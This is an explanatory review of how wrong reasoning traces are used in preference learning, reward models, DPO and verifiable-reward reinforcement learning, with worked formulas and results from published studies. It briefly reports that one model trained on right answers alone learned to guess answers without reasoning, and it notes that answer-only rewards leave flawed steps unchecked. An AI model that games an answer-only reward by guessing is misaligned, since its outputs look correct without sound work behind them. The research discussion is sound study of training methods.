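# Incorrect reasoning traces in preference learning and reward-model training: when they help and when they harm

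## What reasoning traces are and how training uses wrong ones

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers use these traces in training, especially for mathematics, code and other work with checkable answers. Models make mistakes, so large samples of traces usually contain many wrong ones. Developers can discard the wrong traces, train a model to avoid them, use them to teach a second model to recognize bad solutions, or train on them as though they were correct. Researchers disagree about which of these to do.

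Take a small problem. A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls remain? The answer is 18, and a model might reach it, or miss it, in any of these ways:

| Name | Trace | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls baked. 48 − 30 = 18. | 18, right | Sound |
| Lucky | The baker sold 30 rolls and a tray holds 12, so 30 − 12 = 18. | 18, right | Flawed |
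| Slip | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. 44 − 30 = 14. | 14, wrong | One false step |
| Muddled | 4 + 12 = 16 rolls baked. 16 + 30 = 46. | 46, wrong | Flawed throughout |

The arithmetic in the lucky trace is correct, since 30 − 12 = 18, but subtracting a tray from the sales has nothing to do with the question.

A trace is right or wrong according to its final answer, and sound or flawed according to its steps, where a single invalid step is enough to make it flawed. The answer is easy to check because a program can compare it with an answer key. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, sort traces into positive and negative by final answer, and they warn that a negative trace can contain valid steps and a positive one invalid steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and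 outcome-based feedback*, had already measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with wrong answers, while trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose traces have at least one incorrect step. They measured trace error because a filter on answers removes traces with wrong answers but keeps flawed traces that reach the right one.

Soundness is harder to define, and the definitions in use differ. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, look for the first step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant science or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They don't count it as an error to try an approach and drop it, or to make a plausible claim without a proof. The auditing instructions in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) are stricter and list guessing and skipped steps among the flaws. A trace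 containing only the words "18 rolls remain" could pass the first test but would fail the second.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on human judgement by using synthetic word problems whose full structure is available to a program. Its checker tests, among other things, whether each step uses the quantities that the problem prescribes, so a trace like the lucky one would fail. But it doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so a trace like the muddled one, which takes the right numbers but adds where it should multiply or subtract, could pass.

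### How training uses traces

After a model has learned from general text, developers post-train it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the formulas below, $x$ is a problem, $y$ is a trace with its final answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. Logarithms are natural.

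Imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability of every token in the training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. No term in this formula depends on whether the trace is right. A model that trains on the slip trace becomes more likely to multiply trays by rolls, which is correct, and more likely to write 44 as the product, which is not.

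Rejection sampling puts a filter in front of imitation. The developer samples several traces, keeps those with a correct final answer and fine-tunes on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, repeat this in a loop, and show that it approximates a reinforcement-learning update with the gradient

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_i = a_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

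where $\hat{y}_i$ is a sampled trace, $\hat{a}_i$ its final answer and $a_i$ the correct one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so a wrong trace contributes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues state the assumption behind the filter openly: reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. They also saw a cost. A problem that the model always fails gives no training signal, so for those problems they show the model the answer and have it write a new trace that arrives there.

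A reward model is a second model that scores responses. The usual kind learns from pairs, and it rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

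with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the clean trace scores 1.5 and the slip trace 0.5. The difference is 1, the model puts the probability that the clean trace is better at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Adding the same constant to both scores would change nothing. For mathematics the pair can come straight from the answer check, with a right trace as chosen and a wrong one as rejected, and Lambert notes that this is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

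A verifier, or outcome reward model, needs no pairs. It estimates whether a solution is correct, and each trace carries its own label $c$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c \log p_t + (1-c)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the verifier's predicted probability, at token $t$, that the outcome is correct. Every token gets the label of the whole trace, so in the slip trace the sensible opening "4 × 12" is labeled 0, as is the false 44 that follows it. A process reward model scores each step separately, which avoids this problem but requires a label for every step.

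Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of pairs and does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard aim of preference training, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model that does best on this aim has a known form,

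$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the response under the model, divided by its probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends only on the problem, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley–Terry formula. That leaves a loss in terms of the model's own probabilities:

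$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big).$$

In this example, the clean trace is the chosen response and the slip trace is the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Some steps later, the chosen log-ratio is +2 and the rejected log-ratio is −3, so the clean trace is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model and the slip trace about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. The gradient raises the probability of the chosen trace and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight shrinks as the margin grows (0.5 at the start, 0.38 now), so pairs that the model already orders well affect the update less.

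Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and the same loss, but the clean trace would have lost almost two thirds of its probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the chosen response becomes less likely while the loss improves.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, states the aim as

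$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift from the reference model. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced: it samples a group of traces for one problem and weights each by its advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is the reward of trace $i$. If the four bakery traces formed a group, the clean and lucky traces would get the same positive advantage, and the slip and muddled traces the same negative one. A group of wrong traces alone would get no advantages at all, because every reward would equal the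 mean. The steps play no part in any of this. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rewards the answer and the output format and leaves the content of the trace unchecked.

### The roles of a wrong trace

*DeepSeekMath* also describes the methods in a common form. Each follows the gradient of a trace's log-probability multiplied by a coefficient, which differs between methods. For the slip trace, imitation training sets the coefficient to 1, so the trace becomes more likely. Rejection sampling sets it to 0. DPO makes it negative when the slip trace is the rejected response, and GRPO does so when the group contains at least one right trace, so in these cases the trace becomes less likely.

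The slip trace might be the rejected half of a preference pair. RLVR treats it in much the same way, except that it compares the trace with a whole group of others instead of just one. The trace might also be a low-scored example for a reward model, in which case the model that solves problems never trains on it directly and is affected only later, through the reward model's scores. Researchers call a trace used in any of these ways a negative. Training either makes it less likely or teaches a reward model to score it low. The slip trace might instead be text to imitate, in which case training makes every token in it more likely, including the 44.

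A trace marked wrong may also be mislabelled. If the answer key misprints 18 as 14, the slip trace is labelled right and the clean trace wrong. DPO would then take the slip trace as the chosen response and the clean trace as the rejected one, and rejection sampling would keep the slip trace and discard the clean one. Label noise is the share of traces or steps that are mislabelled, in either direction. The lucky trace's label is correct about its answer but wrong about its steps, so whether it counts as noise depends on what the developer wanted the label to mean.

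Who wrote the trace also matters. A model's own traces (on-policy) contain the mistakes that model tends to make. Teacher traces (off-policy) come from another model, often a stronger one, and may contain errors the student would never make on its own.

Much of the apparent disagreement about wrong traces comes from mixing these roles. Setlur and colleagues and Chandra and colleagues both argue that a model can gain from traces with incorrect answers, but they use the traces differently. Setlur and colleagues lower the probability of such traces, and reject plain fine-tuning on them because it would encourage more errors. Chandra and colleagues do use plain fine-tuning. Knowing that a trace works well as a negative example is little help in judging whether a model should copy it, and a verifier might still learn from pairs on which DPO fails.

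### Three views and where they part

Setlur and colleagues argue that models should train against wrong traces, because a well-chosen failure shows which step a model must get right. Chandra and colleagues argue for imitating wrong traces, because many contain mostly valid reasoning in a style close to the student model's own, and the student can learn from the valid parts. A third view is that wrong traces are hazardous. Training against them can also make similar right traces less likely, a risk Razin and colleagues analyse, and imitating them can teach the model their errors.

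Most of the experiments, whether they find that wrong traces help or harm, use models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and their findings may not carry over to the largest systems or to other subjects. Most also measure success by the final answer, using either accuracy or pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Neither measure distinguishes traces with correct reasoning from those that reach the right answer despite errors.

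Views differ on four questions. The first is which wrong traces make good negatives, and whether a near miss like the slip trace teaches more than a hopeless case like the muddled one. The second is whether a reward model trained on wrong traces learns to recognise bad steps or only the surface features of solutions that end in wrong answers. The third is how large a share of the training traces can be flawed before later reasoning gets worse. The fourth is how much error in the marks a model can tolerate, since mistaken marks make every method that relies on them sometimes train the model in the wrong direction.

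## The case for training models against wrong traces

The main argument for training against wrong traces is that they can reveal a model's own mistakes. Imitating right traces also reinforces any unnecessary or false steps in them. A wrong trace that the model wrote itself contains a point where a solution that could still have succeeded became one that could not, and this point identifies the mistake that leads the model to a wrong answer. Training that finds this point can target the mistake without penalizing the sound steps. A second argument is that reinforcing only a model's successes tends to narrow it to a few ways of solving a problem, while suppressing its failures keeps other ways available.

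Setlur and colleagues made the first argument in June 2024, using DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, open models that are now several generations old. The argument from variety came a year later, and other groups have since tested it on more models.

### What a filter on answers lets through

The 2024 study used two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then among the strongest models available, wrote new problems in the style of each set and solved them. The smaller models improved slowly by imitating these solutions. Each doubling of the number of synthetic problems removed about 10% of the remaining test errors on GSM8K (error fell roughly as the number of problems to the power −0.15) and about 3% on MATH (power −0.05).

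Training on the model's own correct traces worked better than training on solutions from stronger models. Setlur and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model, kept up to four different correct ones, and trained the original DeepSeek model on those. The resulting model did as well as one trained on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Part of the gain came from having several solutions to each problem, but even one of the model's own traces per problem beat the stronger models' solution by more than 1%. They argue that a model's own text is easier to fit because the model already finds it fairly probable, whereas unfamiliar text encourages memorising.

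When the researchers held the problems fixed and added more of the model's own traces that reached the right answer, up to 50,000, accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They suspected that some of these traces contained bad steps, which checking only the final answer could not catch. In one example, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that, so she still needs $5. The model's trace correctly adds the gifts to get 45, then includes an unused step stating that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, before halving 100 to get 50 and subtracting 45. The final answer is right, but training on this trace makes the model more likely to repeat the needless doubling in other problems, where it may lead to a wrong answer.

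To test this, they deliberately made the problem worse. For each question, they collected steps after which the fine-tuned model usually failed and inserted them at random between the steps of correct traces. Every trace still ended in the correct answer, so a filter on final answers would have kept them all. A model trained on this data did worse than the imitation model that had supplied the traces, and it often produced more such steps itself. Training against wrong traces with the step-level method described below then raised accuracy by more than 6%.

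### The value and advantage of a step

The method needs a way to say how good a single step is. Setlur and colleagues borrow two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value of a step is the chance that the solution ends in the right answer if the model continues from there:

$$Q_i = \mathbb{E}_{y_{i+1:L} \sim \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:i})}\big[r(y)\big],$$

where $y_{1:i}$ is the trace up to and including step $i$, $\tilde\pi$ is whatever model writes the remaining steps, and $r$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a step is the change it makes to that chance, $A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$.

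Take the slip trace from the bakery problem, written out in four steps, and suppose the model solves this problem 60% of the time.

| Step | Text | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing written yet) | 0.6 | |
| 1 | There are 4 trays. | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Each tray holds 12 rolls. | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 × 12 = 44 rolls baked. | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 44 − 30 = 14 rolls remain. | 0 | 0 |

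Step three is the first mistake, and the entire drop in value happens there. Step four leads to a wrong answer, but its advantage is 0 because the value was already 0. The value after step three also depends on the model. If a model reread its work and caught the mistake a tenth of the time, the value there would be 0.1, and the same step would lower the value by less.

Ordinary DPO does not account for these differences. When this trace is the rejected response, the loss penalizes all four steps, even though the first two are true and the subtraction in the last is correct.

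A step's value has to be estimated by sampling, which means having the model finish the trace from that step several times and counting the successes. Setlur and colleagues let the model try five times and count the step as good if any attempt succeeds. This best-of-5 policy gives a cleaner signal. If each attempt has a 0.6 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99, so a single set of five attempts almost always gives a 1, while a step from which the model cannot recover still gives a 0.

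### Turning step values into training pairs

Their algorithm, per-step DPO, takes over a method from earlier work by Hwang and colleagues and runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune a model on right traces.
2. For each problem, sample wrong traces from that model (they used eight).
3. Estimate the value of every step in each wrong trace.
4. Find the first step with the lowest value and cut the trace off just after it.
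5. Train with DPO, using a right trace as the chosen response and the shortened wrong trace as the rejected one.

In the bakery example the rejected response is steps one to three. Step four drops out, so training no longer penalises a correct subtraction.

The complete version also takes rejected responses from traces with correct answers. It finds the first low-value step in such a trace, cuts the trace at that point, and uses the fragment as a rejected response. The trace about Betty's wallet could then supply a rejected response even though its answer is correct. On MATH, this addition lowered test error at every data size tested.

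Models trained on wrong traces in this way did about as well as models trained by imitation on eight times as many synthetic problems, compared with twice as many for models trained on their own right traces. The gain appeared with both models and on both problem sets. Ordinary DPO, which paired right traces with whole wrong ones, did not beat the imitation baseline. Its accuracy fell as the number of problems rose, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent this. Choosing the pairs whose texts differed most helped somewhat, but the step-level method still did better. Setlur and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to whole-trace pairs assigning the wrong credit to individual steps, though likelihood displacement could also have contributed.

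The factor of eight refers to the number of problems and solutions obtained from a stronger model, not to computation. If each problem has eight wrong traces of four steps each, sampling five completions per step adds 160 completions per problem. This is worthwhile only when new problems are scarce and sampling takes little compute.

### What the equivalence theorem proves

The study also includes a theorem that links DPO to reinforcement learning. It assumes a particular set of pairs. Both responses in a pair share the same opening steps, sampled from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, and differ only in the next step. The choice between the two next steps follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with advantages in the place of rewards. Under these assumptions, the model that does best on the DPO loss is also the one that maximises

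$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\sum_{i} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{A_i/\beta}\right].$$

This trains the model to imitate its own traces, with a large weight on steps that raise the chance of success and a weight close to zero on steps that greatly reduce it. The proof applies the DPO derivation to each step, and the solution has the same form as before: $\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{sft}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, e^{A_i/\beta}$.

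Suppose that at step three the model writes 48 with probability 0.6 and 44 with probability 0.4, and that it always succeeds after 48 and always fails after 44. The value before the step is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.4 and −0.6. With $\beta = 0.3$, the setting used for GSM8K, the weights are about 3.79 and 0.135. Multiplying the old probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives 0.98 for the correct product, 48, and 0.02 for 44. Steps one and two have an advantage of 0, so they keep their old probabilities if every alternative to them also has an advantage of 0.

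The theorem describes an ideal optimum with exact advantages. In the main experiments, the chosen response is a complete right trace that need not share any opening with the rejected fragment, and the values are rough estimates, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but does not strictly apply to it. It also does not show that the trained model will do better on new problems. Setlur and colleagues offer a separate bound on the gain over the imitation model, which shrinks as the estimates overstate the true advantages. Overstatement is a risk when a model nearly always writes a useless step and still reaches the right answer on its training problems, because sampling then gives that step a high value and training reinforces it.

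In a toy experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small model with 125 million parameters, to find a path in a star-shaped graph with two arms, from the centre to a named end point. Only the first move is hard, because the rest of the path can be copied from the input. Imitation on 30,000 such graphs led the model to memorise the first move for each one, which doesn't help on new graphs. When the researchers switched to step-level training early, after 60 or 200 rounds of imitation, test error dropped sharply. Switching after 580 rounds brought no improvement over imitation. Wrong traces can teach a model only about failures it still produces, and by then the model had memorised the training graphs, so its first move no longer looked like a mistake.

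### Training on wrong traces alone

Every method so far keeps a right trace on the other side of the comparison, so the right traces might be doing most of the work. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, removed them. They start from RLVR with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and split its loss into two parts:

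$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVR}} = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y \text{ right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]}_{\text{reward right traces}} \; + \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]}_{\text{penalise wrong traces}}.$$

Each part can train a model by itself. They tried both on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, using MATH's 7,500 training problems and eight sampled traces per problem. For comparison, they ran GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well a trace is going. They drew 256 answers per test problem from the larger model and calculated pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 256. Its percentage scores on MATH and on AIME 2025, a hard school competition, were as follows.

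| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Right traces only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong traces only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right traces at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct solution came within a point of models trained with the full algorithms on its first attempt at MATH, and it solved more problems than they did when given many attempts. Training on right traces alone also raised first-attempt accuracy, but it lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by almost six points. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

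The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of preliminary reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that reasoning switched off, so they knew it could perform better than it was doing. Training on wrong traces alone brought its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached with the reasoning switched on. GRPO reached 93.9%, and training on right traces alone brought no improvement.

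Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, helps explain the pattern. It fell quickly under training on right traces but stayed near its original level under training on wrong ones. A model with low entropy produces similar attempts, so sampling more of them adds little.

### Where the lost probability goes

A penalty says which token to avoid and leaves open which to prefer. Zhu and colleagues answer this with the gradient for a single token. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let $p_s$ be the probability of the token $s$ that the model sampled in a wrong trace, and $p_v$ that of any other token $v$. One training step changes the logits in proportion to

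$$\Delta z_s \propto -\,p_s(1-p_s), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto +\,p_v\,p_s .$$

Say the model sampled a wrong token with probability 0.5, and two others had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The changes are −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 for the sampled token, 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.15 for the second and 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10 for the third. Adding exactly these amounts to the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. The loss in their training code also divides by the token's earlier probability, which would double all three changes here.

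By contrast, if the model samples the second token and is rewarded for a right answer, the changes are −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. The third token is pushed down even if it would have led to another correct solution, which is how training on successes narrows the range of solutions the model produces.

The penalty is also small where the model is confident. A token with a probability of 0.99, perhaps an ordinary piece of grammar in a wrong trace, gets a change of only −0.0099. Once the model stops producing wrong traces for a problem, the updates for that problem stop too.

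The penalty raises the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so it helps when the correct token is already among the most likely alternatives. If the sampled wrong token in the example instead had a probability of 0.5, a second wrong token 0.499 and the correct one 0.001, the second wrong token would gain 0.2495 and the correct one only 0.0005. Training may later sample and penalise the second wrong token too, but with thousands of possible tokens, reaching the correct one can take a long time. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing the penalty as refining the model's existing knowledge rather than introducing wholly new behaviour.

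*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) builds a general argument on the same mechanism. It argues that specifying what to avoid is more efficient because errors are discrete and can be listed, while good responses vary continuously with context. That may suit safety rules, where a short list of prohibitions can achieve a lot, but it fits mathematics badly. The bakery problem has one right answer and endless wrong ones, and ruling out 14 and 46 does little to point the model to 18 unless it was already likely to give that answer.

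### Which models can learn from wrong traces alone

If the mechanism depends on prior knowledge, it should fail on tasks the model can barely do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran that test two months after the original result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The scores, again in per cent:

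| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Both kinds of trace | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Right traces only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong traces only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

Neither model could solve the puzzles at the start, and training on wrong traces alone didn't improve them. Training on right traces alone helped a good deal, presumably because even a rare success shows the model something it would otherwise seldom write. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong traces alone works where the model is already proficient. Llama's mathematics results complicate this conclusion, because they count Llama and mathematics as a weak pairing of model and task, yet wrong traces alone brought most of the gain available there and slightly more than right traces did. A starting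 accuracy of about a third seems to be enough for wrong traces alone to help, but one near zero is not.

In December 2025, Tang, Zhan and colleagues published a more damaging reply, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained three models on only right or only wrong traces and found that the outcome varied with the model's earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models in the original study, still gained from either kind of trace alone, though less than from both together. With wrong traces alone, its pass@32 was comparable to full DAPO but no better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without such preparation, learned to guess answers without working through the problem when trained on right traces alone,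 and ended up producing garbled text when trained on wrong traces alone.

The garbling is consistent with how the token gradient works. Each penalty takes probability from a likely token and spreads it over the others, and with no reward to counteract this, the model can drift into text it would never normally write. Zhu and colleagues had reported a milder version, in which accuracy declined when negative-only training ran for more than a few hundred gradient steps. A small weight on right traces prevented the decline. The runs by Tang and colleagues lasted 300 rounds of sampling, each divided into many smaller updates, so they probably went well past that point. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same schedule without this failure.

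So wrong traces suffice by themselves only for some models. The same study supports fairly well the weaker claim that training should weight wrong traces more heavily than right ones. Tang and colleagues varied the two weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best validation results when right traces counted half as much as wrong ones. They also tested the mixture that Zhu and colleagues had proposed, which gives right traces a tenth of the weight of wrong ones. Averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and programming, it beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points. These gains are small, about the size of the reported variation between measurements, but they appeared on every model, including the two that negative-only training had harmed.

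The December study also found that models trained on right traces reused more word sequences from earlier correct solutions, while models trained on wrong traces produced more new ones. Giving extra weight to the most probable tokens in wrong traces kept the model's entropy up. The group's method, based on these findings, gives extra weight to those tokens and to improbable tokens in right traces early in training, then reduces both weights. On Qwen3-8B-Base it averaged 53.2% over three mathematics tests, and 50.8% without the emphasis on wrong traces. The reduction matters because heavy penalties widened the gap between the probabilities computed during training and those used for sampling, which can make training collapse.

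### Replies from 2026

Work from 2026 mostly assumes that wrong traces are useful and studies how to penalize them. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) separates the training gradient into the parts that come from tokens with positive and negative advantages. The two parts were similar in size, but the negative part was closer to the direction of the total update, at an average angle of 28.0°, compared with 40.5° for the positive part. The paper interprets this to mean that correcting errors drives learning more than reinforcing successes does. The angles support a narrower claim, that negative samples largely set the direction in which the model moves. The puzzle results above show that moving in that direction may not improve the model.

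*EAPO* (2026) provides some evidence from outside mathematics, applying the split to open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B. As in mathematics, wrong samples raised entropy and lengthened the answers. But reward rose faster with wrong samples than with right ones, whereas Tang and colleagues found that weighting right traces more heavily made reward rise faster. The speed of learning therefore seems to depend on the task, while the effect on variety looks more stable.

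The largest recent gains come from programming. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider tasks where a check can prove a solution wrong but not right, as with a short list of software tests. They penalise traces that fail and never reward those that pass. Two safeguards limit the penalty. It fades once a wrong trace has become less likely than it was under the reference model, and it scales with the share of traces in the group that passed, so a group in which every trace failed has no effect. In their experiments, this version did better than two plain forms of negative-only training.

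On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their Qwen3-4B model solved 67.0% of problems within 512 attempts, compared with 51.1% for the untrained model and 48.5% for one trained with GRPO. With a single attempt, their model solved 26.9%, the untrained model 25.0% and the GRPO model 37.2%. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, their model scored slightly below the untrained model at one attempt and well above it at 512. The gains at 512 attempts suggest that training on failures alone can do more than preserve variety, since the trained model solved problems that the untrained model had missed in hundreds of samples. The weak single-attempt scores are a drawback that was hardly visible in the MATH results of 2025. They make GRPO the better choice for someone who needs the first answer to be right rather than someone who can check many candidate programs.

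Penalising every token in a wrong trace equally can also suppress valid tokens, because right and wrong traces share many of them. *ResRL* (2026) addresses this by comparing the model's internal representations of the two kinds of trace and penalising a wrong one only for the ways it differs from the right ones. Setlur and colleagues (2024) pursued the same aim by estimating the value of each step, which requires extra sampling that *ResRL* avoids.

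Researchers still disagree about whether to train on problems where every sampled trace is wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, and Xu and colleagues deliberately exclude them because there is no known better trace to push the model towards. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) proposes using them. Its algorithm trains as usual on problems where at least one trace succeeds. Where all of them fail, it scores each trace and gives the heaviest penalties to those where the model was still uncertain and had plausible alternatives, because a small push there may be enough to produce the first success.

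## The case for imitating wrong traces

Penalising a wrong trace makes its valid steps less likely along with its errors. In December 2025, Chandra and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on wrong traces as though they were right. They expected the models to gain from the valid steps in these traces and from a style close to the models' own. A month later, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported in *Learning from Mistakes* that models trained only on wrong mathematics traces do better in other subjects than models trained only on right ones.

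Later work supports the first claim fairly well, at least for traces with small errors. The second did not reappear in a better-controlled test.

### Valid steps in wrong traces

A model that copies the slip trace from the bakery problem learns its valid opening, "4 × 12", as well as the false product, 44. Imitation training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, so scattered slips are much less harmful than a shared misconception. Suppose 100 training traces multiply 4 by 12. The product is 48 in 55 of them, and the rest contain a dozen different wrong products. A model that fits these traces perfectly gives 48 a probability of 0.55. With greedy decoding, which Chandra and colleagues used in their tests, the model always picks the most probable token, so it writes 48 every time. If 60 of the traces had instead contained the same wrong product, 44, it would always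 write 44.

Chandra and colleagues describe any set of traces as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \lambda P_c(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda) P_e(y \mid x),$$

where $P_c$ is the distribution of correct steps, $P_e$ that of incorrect steps, and $\lambda$ the proportion of steps that are correct. Right and wrong traces are both mixtures of this kind, and the final answer is only a rough guide to $\lambda$.

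One of their examples shows how rough a guide the final answer is to the quality of the reasoning. A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course, which can be done in 9 ways. The trace with the right answer counts the 3 selections that contain both mathematics courses, counts the same 3 again under two other descriptions, and adds 3 + 3 + 3. The other trace correctly splits the problem into the cases of both mathematics courses, algebra alone and geometry alone. It then miscounts the ways to pick two courses from the remaining three as 6 instead of 3, and ends with 15. A model would learn a better method from the trace with the wrong answer, but rejection sampling would keep only the one with the right answer.

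They also checked by hand ten right and ten wrong traces from each of two teacher models. With Gemma-2-27B, four of the right traces had flawed reasoning and six of the wrong ones had only minor problems. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the counts were two and seven. These samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that both cases are common.

### Human-written, right and wrong training sets

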